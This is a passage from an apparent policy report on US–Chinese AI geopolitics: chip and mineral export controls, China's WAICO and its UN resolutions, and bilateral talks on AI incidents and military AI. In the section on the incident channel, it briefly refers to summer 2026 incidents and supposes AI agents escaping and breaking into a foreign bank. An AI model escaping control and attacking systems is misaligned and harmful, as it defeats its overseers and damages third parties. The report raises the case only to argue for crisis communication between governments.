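The offer fits the priority governments at the UN gave to capacity-building. Its loans and engineers might reach a health ministry sooner than a UN programme would, but the help comes with American products.

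Kratsios promised partners that American companies would build the infrastructure and "it's yours". Buyers would own it but not fully control it, because US export rules still affect whether they can resell the chips or rent them to Chinese companies.

### Where Washington still cooperates

At an Atlantic Council event on 1 June 2026, Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that officials were still discussing this and had not decided how to proceed.

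The distinction between governing AI and cooperating on its harms is useful but hard to maintain. Two countries cannot coordinate their responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks for long without agreeing on what to report, how quickly and to whom, and those agreements are rules. Washington seems to distinguish between arrangements by who takes part and whether a permanent body supervises the participants.

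Other American decisions fit this reading. In September 2025 Trump offered an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The United States also endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

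### Whether absence leaves the rules to China

CSIS argues that American withdrawal leaves a gap in leadership that China appears ready to fill, at the UN and elsewhere. The Action Plan strengthens this objection because it lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy goal, which American officials can hardly do if they don't take part. If Chinese companies have shaped standards for surveillance technology, that is a reason to send more American engineers to the meetings where standards are set.

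The administration answers that the real contest is over whose technology the world uses. At the June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said it was a "myth" that global AI governance was developing in the UN or in WAICO, China's new AI organisation. CSIS itself partly supports this argument, saying that meaningful global rules are difficult without the country that leads in the technology. China can gain influence over a UN text, but the text will not bind American companies.

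Washington can also point to international support. The AI Opportunity statement had 35 signatories, while 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. The comparison is rough, since founding an organisation is a bigger commitment for a government than endorsing a statement. In September 2026 the journalist Ashley Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were isolated in opposing ground rules for AI. This fits the speeches in New York that week, but it is less true of binding rules, since neither the United States nor China joined the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries who called for binding safety measures before the Assembly.

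The objection is strongest for long-lasting technical rules. A country can ignore a General Assembly resolution more easily than a data format or testing method that manufacturers have built into their products. The United States works on standards for AI agents at home, but other countries are more likely to adopt standards they helped write.

### Whether allies can rely on American AI

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The timing was awkward for the export programme. Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The restrictions also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which could have helped to test the models.

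Kerry writes that the administration "set fire to its own strategy". He compares the episode to 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology companies. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Washington later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States.

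Some governments were already looking for alternatives. Kerry reports that about 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these must have begun before June, so the total does not measure the effect of the order. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call", which suggests it deepened an existing worry.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before Congress in July, saying that it responded to national security concerns and was a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The administration can add that it lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, and that ten members joined Pax Silica while foreigners still had no general access to the models.

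Kessler explains why the government acted, but a foreign hospital or bank needs to know when it might act again. Rasser (2026) observes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models, so officials resort to emergency controls. The government could meet much of the objection by publishing its criteria and setting a notice period, and it would still have the power to block a dangerous model. The new Pax Silica memberships are only modest evidence of trust, because joining required little of the members and the coalition is mainly about supply chains.

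Membership in Pax Silica has not protected partners from the chip rules. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet the rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for AI chips going there. Whatever the risk of diversion in Singapore, a government weighing the American offer will notice that a partner can face new restrictions within a year of signing.

Kratsios's best answer for such a government is open models. A country that downloads a model's weights and runs them in its own data centre can keep using them whatever Washington later decides, and he offered American open-source models as a way to do this. But the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and a few months ahead of its best American rival. Kratsios responded to the Chinese competition by saying that American models come without "embedded political orthodoxies", which may matter more to some buyers than Kimi's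 lead.

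## China's case at the UN and its new AI organization

American chip controls mainly affect Chinese companies, so most governments have little reason to take sides over them. Chinese diplomats at the UN therefore seldom ask for help buying Nvidia chips. They argue instead that every country has a right to technology, that a few powers are withholding it, and that developing countries lose the most. China has put versions of this argument into General Assembly resolutions and, since July 2026, into the aims of its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

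### A right to peaceful use

The idea comes from nuclear law. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons also protect peaceful trade in the materials they cover. China wants to extend this right to science and technology in general, which no treaty has done.

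China has challenged export controls at the UN through a resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen (2025), told the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security that the Assembly had already adopted the resolution three times. He said it urges "relevant countries to lift undue restrictions on export control" and calls for a dialogue on the subject at the General Assembly. He added that China wanted states to draw up guiding principles on peaceful uses.

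Shen named no country or product in that part of his speech. This makes the text useful to China, because a government that was once refused a satellite part or a laboratory machine can support it even if it does not care about AI chips.

The three votes were divided. The United States and most European governments opposed the resolution, which drew support mainly from developing countries. Opponents had reason for concern, because states could use the word "undue" to challenge any control they disliked. A dialogue at the Assembly would also move discussion of export controls from groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where supplier states write the lists, to a body where their customers outnumber them.

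China's best argument is fairness. Most countries have no seat in the supplier groups, yet the controls affect them. American chip rules have also applied well beyond China, including the cancelled caps on India and Switzerland and the new licence requirements for Malaysia and Brazil. Governments in those countries have their own reasons to object to the rules.

The main reply to China's nuclear comparison is that the right to nuclear energy was part of a bargain in which states let inspectors count their nuclear material. Nobody inspects what a data centre computes, and the same chip can run software for a hospital or an army, so a supplier has only the buyer's word that the use is peaceful. Inspections of large data centres would make China's claim much stronger, but Shen did not propose them.

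Lifting the controls on China would also do little for many of the countries China speaks on behalf of. The United States does not require a licence to send AI chips to most of Africa, where shortages of money, electricity and engineers are bigger obstacles. China itself restricts exports of critical minerals, so it objects only to some export controls.

Shen's speech contained a second inconsistency. He insisted that there was "no exception to the consensus-based approach" for a new UN process on cybersecurity, but China did not apply that standard to its peaceful-uses resolution. Most governments similarly prefer consensus only when they might lose a vote.

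### The resolution that passed without a vote

China had more success with a resolution on AI capacity-building, A/RES/78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It calls on the international community to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems. Nichols, reporting for Reuters, wrote that it was meant to increase international cooperation on building AI capacity.

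This text was easier to accept partly because it is mostly about helping poorer countries, which few governments want to oppose in public. Its passage on the business environment does not mention export controls, and a government that restricts chip sales can say that a security measure is not discrimination. The wording also applies only to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the American resolution that the Assembly had adopted in March. China had let that resolution pass without a vote, and the Biden administration, which still wanted common texts on AI, did the same for China's.

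China then used the agreed wording against the United States. On the day of the vote, Ambassador Fu Cong told reporters that new American restrictions did not foster an inclusive business environment and urged Washington to reverse them. The restrictions were draft rules, published the month before, that would ban some American investments in Chinese AI companies and require investors to report others. Fu said the American position would divide the world over standards and rules for AI.

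The United States had not agreed to Fu's interpretation, and the resolution gave him no legal claim. But it let him present a complaint about American policy as a request that the United States follow a text it had accepted. China could not do this with the peaceful-uses resolution, because the United States had voted against it.

The phrase has since spread. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked the Security Council for an "open, inclusive, just and non-discriminatory environment for scientific and technological development", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Ma dropped the word "business" and widened the subject from AI to all science and technology. He also called on countries to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism" and to keep AI peaceful, secure and controllable.

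Fu's two speeches to the Council in 2026 drew on both resolutions. In September he spoke of each country's right to choose its AI products, which is close to the language of an open market. In November he spoke of the right to use technology for peaceful purposes. He did not need to mention Nvidia in either speech for the other members to understand that he meant the restrictions on chip exports.

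### The Group of Friends

In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal set of governments that supports a cause and has no decision-making power. After the 2024 resolution, China and Zambia set up one for cooperation on AI capacity-building. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said that by May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and run three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. A fourth event, organised with the UN's economic and social department, was due at the end of that month in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

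Two hundred people is roughly one official for each UN member, which is enough to build contacts in many ministries but not to give a country a trained workforce. A short workshop for officials also does not provide access to computing power, which Fu listed among the subjects for further cooperation.

In that speech, Fu said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", and he backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. He did not mention export controls, which was probably sensible. Some governments that want training are more comfortable attending a workshop if nobody asks them to side with China against the United States.

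### Xi's speech in Shanghai

China has also issued plans outside UN procedures. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stressed national sovereignty and described AI as a global public good. China followed it with a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It has since added an "AI+" initiative for using AI in industry, public services and culture. These plans overlap a good deal, and none created a permanent body.

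Xi combined the complaint about restrictions with the promise of help at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He said AI should not be a "solo performance by any single country". He also warned of "historical injustice in AI", which closer partnerships could help prevent.

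China has long objected to "overstretching", and the objection has some merit. A government can describe almost any advantage in AI as a security matter, and American officials have changed their minds about which chips are dangerous, as they did with the H20 and H200. But their inconsistency does not show that no chips should be restricted, and Xi's government also treats technology as a security matter.

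Xi's two specific promises were that China would give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather forecasting and early warnings, and provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, about ten times the pace of the Group of Friends' workshops. Each country in the Group of 77, which has more than 130, would get fewer than eight places a year if they were shared equally.

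The weather tool may prove the more valuable of the two, because storm warnings save lives and running a trained forecasting model takes much less computing power than building one. Countries that rely on the tool will also depend on whoever maintains it.

### WAICO's founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed an AI cooperation organisation at the same conference a year earlier, on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China still needed other governments to join, although Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* treated the announcement as the launch. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were promoting the organisation in June 2026 alongside a white paper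 on global governance.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but the organisation is separate from the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

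*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* is the fullest outside account of the agreement. It comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, and describes two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies such as working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join WAICO.

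WAICO has three priorities:

- It will build capacity through training, joint research, technological cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- It will act as a platform that matches countries seeking AI technology with suppliers, and it will encourage joint work on open-source AI.
- It will support the UN's role in AI, including the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

The term "non-discriminatory" also appears in WAICO's aim, which SESEC describes as an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". But the agreement cannot bind the United States, whose conduct China wants to change, because the United States has not joined.

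The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a grouping of mostly former Soviet states, puts more weight on technical work. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Harmonising standards means getting countries to use the same specifications. This affects trade far more directly than a policy seminar does, because equipment or software approved in one country can then be sold in another.

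Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry explains how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. The voting rules and funding will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council works by consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could block a decision that favoured Chinese suppliers. If China provides most of the budget, it could steer the work without winning any votes, because the Shanghai Secretariat would depend on Chinese money for its projects.

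### From 29 signatories to 38 founding members

The original 29 signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Malaysia, Kenya and Ethiopia. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese government was counting 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership and slightly more than the 35 governments that signed Washington's AI Opportunity statement in June.

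SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, they have about 40 per cent of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two fifths of that share.

The 37 do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. India's absence is the most awkward for China, which presents WAICO as a body for the developing world. The other four early members of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) all signed, but India joined Pax Silica instead. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign either, although their neighbour Oman did.

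Support is uneven even in the regions where WAICO is strongest. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in July. Thailand did not, though its leader came to Shanghai for the conference. In Africa, 13 countries signed and about 40 did not. Some may still be deciding, because SESEC's list covers only the agreement's first two weeks.

Signing the WAICO agreement does not always mean choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan signed it three weeks after joining Pax Silica in late June. Serbia and Georgia, both candidates for EU membership, also signed. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had been members for four months when Washington introduced its licence requirement for AI chips sent to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk of diversion, but the timing helps China's case that the restrictions are not only about China.

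The organization's appeal is more obvious for Russia, Iran and Cuba, members that are under American embargoes and cannot count on buying any American AI.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Xinhua reported three days later that this made China the first country to ratify. On 18 November, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that Russia's foreign ministry would notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

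Beyond this, WAICO has done very little that is publicly visible. In July it was still settling its leadership and internal rules. At the November briefing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would work to get the organisation functioning, so it evidently was not functioning yet. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. There is no public sign so far of a WAICO training course, standard or technology deal. The Chinese government promised the 5,000 training places and the weather tool, and it could deliver both without WAICO.

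This record is not damning, because WAICO is less than five months old and international organisations commonly take a year or more to hire staff and agree on a budget. But it means that people who call WAICO a success or a threat are judging its founding text and membership.

### A service to countries left out

China's case for WAICO starts with representation. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November 2026 that AI governance was badly fragmented and lagging behind the technology's rapid progress, and that developing countries were seriously under-represented. WAICO's membership partly supports the point about representation, since none of the 37 countries on SESEC's list belongs to the OECD or the G7. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart, oriented towards developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, which now works through the OECD.

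But all 37 of these countries had a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belonged to the Global Partnership. A better argument for WAICO is that the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion and may end in 2027. An organisation with its own staff and budget could work year-round on capacity-building, the governments' first priority.

WAICO's existence conflicts somewhat with China's wish to make the UN the main channel for AI governance. A new body outside the UN adds to the fragmentation that Economic Daily complained about, and it could draw officials and money away from Geneva and New York. China answers that WAICO will support UN agreements, in line with the organization's third priority. That is possible, and Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that the UN does not see WAICO as hostile. Whether WAICO supports the UN in practice depends on whether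 it funds UN programmes or builds similar ones in Shanghai.

Li proposed WAICO in July 2025 and Pax Silica began that December, so the idea did not begin as a response to it. Some observers still see WAICO mainly as a move against Washington, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. American policy may well have made China keener to set it up. Pax Silica tries to secure supply chains among producers, while WAICO mostly addresses countries that want to use AI.

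### A channel for Chinese standards and products

Critics think WAICO will mainly spread Chinese technology and the rules that suit it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, by Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, set out the argument in May, two months before the signing. They write that China promotes its approach in international standards bodies and through regional agreements, but that the most important route is infrastructure. Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data centre and Chinese consultants in its offices may find it convenient to copy Chinese regulations too.

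The sum averages only about $200 million per country over roughly nine years, but a few hundred million dollars can pay for much of a small country's government network.

Wong and Fedasiuk worry most about political content. Under a Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, developers must check 4,000 items from any collection of text or images before training a model on it, and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. Chinese law also requires models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and Wong and Fedasiuk say the political slant remains even after researchers remove the basic filters, because it comes from the training data.

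If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese companies would already comply. An American company would have to build a separate version for each of those markets, censor its product or leave. Google faced this choice in China, where it ran a self-censored search engine from 2006 until it withdrew in 2010.

This is a coherent account of what could happen, but there is little evidence that it is happening. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards that China announced with Laos and Cambodia, both now WAICO members, and an agreement with ASEAN on an AI safety network and a joint plan for adopting AI. A joint standard might deal with censorship, or only with technical matters such as data formats. Wong and Fedasiuk also acknowledge that China's engagement may so far have been "more performative than substantive". Governments can also decide to censor their citizens without a Chinese standard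 prompting them.

WAICO's own aims are stronger evidence for the critics. A platform for matching supply and demand will favour the members that have something to supply, which on the current list mostly means China. Harmonised standards raise a similar problem, because someone has to choose the common specification and China has by far the most AI engineers to send to a working group. SESEC, which is less hostile than Wong and Fedasiuk, leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

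China is also limited in what it can supply to its partners. Its own developers are short of computing power, so it seems unlikely that WAICO could send large numbers of advanced chips to Africa or Latin America in the next few years. Models, applications, telecoms equipment and training are more plausible exports. China's best models are free to download, so a country can use them without joining WAICO.

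For most members, the help and the sales will probably come together. An engineer from Togo who trains on Chinese models in Shanghai gains a skill and becomes more likely to recommend those models at home. Washington makes the same assumption when it sends Peace Corps volunteers abroad to help governments use American AI. WAICO would look less like a sales channel if its courses also taught other countries' open models, or if its matching platform listed Indian and Brazilian companies beside Chinese ones. Larger members such as Brazil and Indonesia have reason to press for these changes, because they have technology companies that would like to sell through the platform as well as buy from it.

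## Bargaining between Washington and Beijing over chips, minerals and AI risk

China cannot freely buy the best American chips, but it dominates the supply of several minerals that American and allied factories need. The best known are the rare earths, 17 metals used in, among other things, the strong magnets that chipmaking machines need to move their parts precisely. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips and optical equipment. SIPRI calls China's position in critical materials a de facto monopoly, and China has used it against the United States and Japan.

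Mineral restrictions work faster than chip controls. A factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop within weeks, whereas a Chinese AI lab that cannot buy new chips still has its old ones and falls behind gradually, if at all. But cutting off minerals also gives customers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, much as chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Both governments therefore do better if they threaten more restrictions than they impose.

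### The escalation and truce of 2025

The exchange of trade restrictions began before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, the Biden administration restricted more chipmaking equipment and memory, and in the same month China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, China answered Trump's new tariffs with controls on certain rare earths. These controls also reduced supplies to other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

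American and Chinese officials reached a first deal in Geneva in May 2025. China cut its tariffs and the United States kept a baseline tariff, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). In August Trump extended the suspension of his highest tariffs until 10 November 2025.

The calm ended that autumn. In late September Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their affiliates, to stop those companies from buying through subsidiaries. In October China announced controls on more minerals and on technology for processing rare earths, and some of these applied to foreigners trading outside China. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, who studied China's export controls for a Dutch government research network, call this a turning point for governments that had thought of China mainly as a target of such controls.

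Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed on a truce of about a year. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* gives the American concessions. The journalist Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) list what China has kept on hold:

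- China suspended export controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It also held back extra tariffs, special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 other companies.
- The United States suspended the rule on affiliates and its measures against Chinese shipbuilding and shipping.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but Trump and Xi agreed in September to extend it to 10 January 2027.

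China kept a licensing system, although the White House had announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. At the end of 2025, China began to grant general licences for rare earths, though SIPRI mentions reports that it did so selectively. A year into the truce, shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

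The United States also kept its chip controls. Each government had suspended its newest threat but kept the older controls that gave it most of its bargaining power.

China also has a reason to deliver slowly, because it then still has something to withhold if Washington takes a tougher line. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once. But American officials can treat slow delivery as bad faith, and Congress is already pressing for more restrictions.

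### China's export-control law

China's Export Control Law of 2020 brought scattered rules on military, nuclear and dual-use goods, technologies and services into one framework. The Ministry of Commerce issues most of the licences, and regulations from 2024 add details for dual-use items. China first developed such controls in the late 1990s, mainly to stop weapons from spreading. Qiao-Franco and Creemers think the main purpose is now deterrence and coercion in economic conflict, and that helping Chinese industry is a side benefit.

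Much of China's export control system resembles the American one. China can put foreign companies that do not cooperate with its end-user checks on a watch list, similar to the US Unverified List. It can also bar companies from trading with China by placing them on its Unreliable Entity List. It added more than 50 entities to that list in 2025, up from four in 2024.

China's export controls most closely resemble American ones in their reach beyond national borders. If a German company buys a controlled Chinese material, builds it into a component and sells the component to an American firm on China's control list, it may have broken Chinese law, even though the sale took place outside China. SIPRI notes that only the United States had previously claimed this kind of authority over re-exports, and that China had strongly criticised Washington for doing so. The American foreign direct product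 rule goes further, since it can cover goods that contain no American parts.

China usually requires an export licence rather than banning a sale, and its rules do not usually name a country. But the licensing process can itself be a serious obstacle. In a 2025 survey, European importers complained of long waits and unclear procedures, and some worried about how much information the ministry requested, including photos of their production lines. Companies that provide such photos may be giving them to a government that wants Chinese firms to make the same products.

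In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan, China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users. It also put 20 Japanese companies on its control list and another 20 on its watch list. Neither chips nor tariffs caused that dispute, so China would probably keep using mineral controls even if the United States ended its chip controls.

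### The October 2026 draft on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

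Until a final list comes into force, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The open-source exemption would presumably cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is less certain to cover the next model. If the developer needs even a simplified licence before publishing the weights, officials could delay or refuse the release. They might rarely do so, because free models win China users and goodwill abroad. But a government planning to build a health service on Chinese open models would have to consider that Beijing might one day block the release of the best ones.

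China's draft would control some models but not remote use of chips. A month later, Washington's November 2026 rule did nearly the opposite, removing model weights from the US control list and restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Each government was restricting what the other side most wanted from it. Chinese companies need American computing power, and foreign users of Chinese AI mostly want models they can run themselves.

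### Whether Beijing contradicts itself

SIPRI points out that China expanded its own controls in the same years that it sponsored its three General Assembly resolutions against "undue" export controls. Some of the Chinese controls cover materials that other governments do not generally regard as dual-use, so they go well beyond the multilateral supplier groups' lists.

Beijing replies that its controls protect national security and are therefore not undue. It says foreign armed forces could use Chinese minerals in ways that threaten China, and justified the restrictions on Japan as a way to curb "remilitarization". As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China also accepts that some export controls are legitimate. Chinese officials can add that the United States restricted chips first and that a country under pressure is entitled to respond.

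This reply shows that China is not simply contradicting itself, but it weakens the case its diplomats make at the UN. If a government may decide for itself that its security requires a control, Washington can defend the chip rules on the same grounds. China would need a test that separates legitimate controls from undue ones, and the 2024 resolution only calls on states to formulate "guiding principles as appropriate". The argument about retaliation also does not account for the costs to third countries, whose importers have to apply for licences too.

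The AI draft fits China's position better than the mineral controls do. It would leave online services and published models open to everyone, including the developing countries that China says it represents. But a country that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers would need a licence from Beijing, which is hard to reconcile with Fu Cong's claim that every country has the right to choose AI products.

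### The Beijing summit and the missing chips

In May 2026, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by a US president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build what they called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. They also set up a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The discussions did not cover chip controls.

MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own chips, which had made relief less urgent for Beijing. The United States had also allowed some H200 sales since January, so it had already responded to China's most obvious request. Neither leader would have benefited from a public failure. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade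 was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could build trust.

Though in less of a hurry, China still wanted looser chip controls, which were among Xi's main requests by September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He did not get them. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it while China built up its own suppliers (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China seems to want the controls lifted without becoming dependent on the chips it could then buy.

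### The AI Dialogue and the channel for incidents

At the Beijing summit the two governments had also agreed to resume official talks on AI, which began in Geneva in 2024. The first new round took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

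Trump sounded much less interested four days later. Before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Xi then stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

The summit nevertheless produced an agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in both governments' versions. It has two parts:

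- The countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November.
- They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House calls the first part the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. American officials said that both leaders had accepted Trump's name for the technology, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". This difference is harmless, but a disagreement over the meaning of "incident", which neither version defines, would matter more.

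In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he wanted either side to be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

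The incidents of summer 2026 make the best case for the channel clear. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating for an accident, even if the two countries agreed on nothing else about AI.

A channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other about AI incidents depends on how quickly AI companies tell their own governments, since the companies usually discover incidents first. Officials might also hesitate to report a failure if doing so would reveal a weakness to a rival, or suspect that a warning they receive is cover for a deliberate attack. Regular tests of the channel and an agreed list of reportable incidents would help with both problems.

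### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A missile-defence system that fires automatically would break the first rule but might well satisfy the second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, but does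 not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is better to treat it as an American report of a shared principle than as an arms-control agreement.

The new US rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting. China has threatened to retaliate against such restrictions, yet the truce held and the leaders still planned to meet in Miami in December. This suggests the two governments can keep talking about AI risk while the chip dispute gets worse. It may also mean the talks are too modest for either side to gain much by breaking them off. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but competition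 makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together".

### Two powers and the universal forums

The AI Dialogue fits American policy better than Chinese policy, since Washington rejects global governance but accepts deals with chosen partners. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the Dialogue marked a change in China's position, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should remain the main channel and that talks with Washington were also an important way to advance "AI for good globally" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

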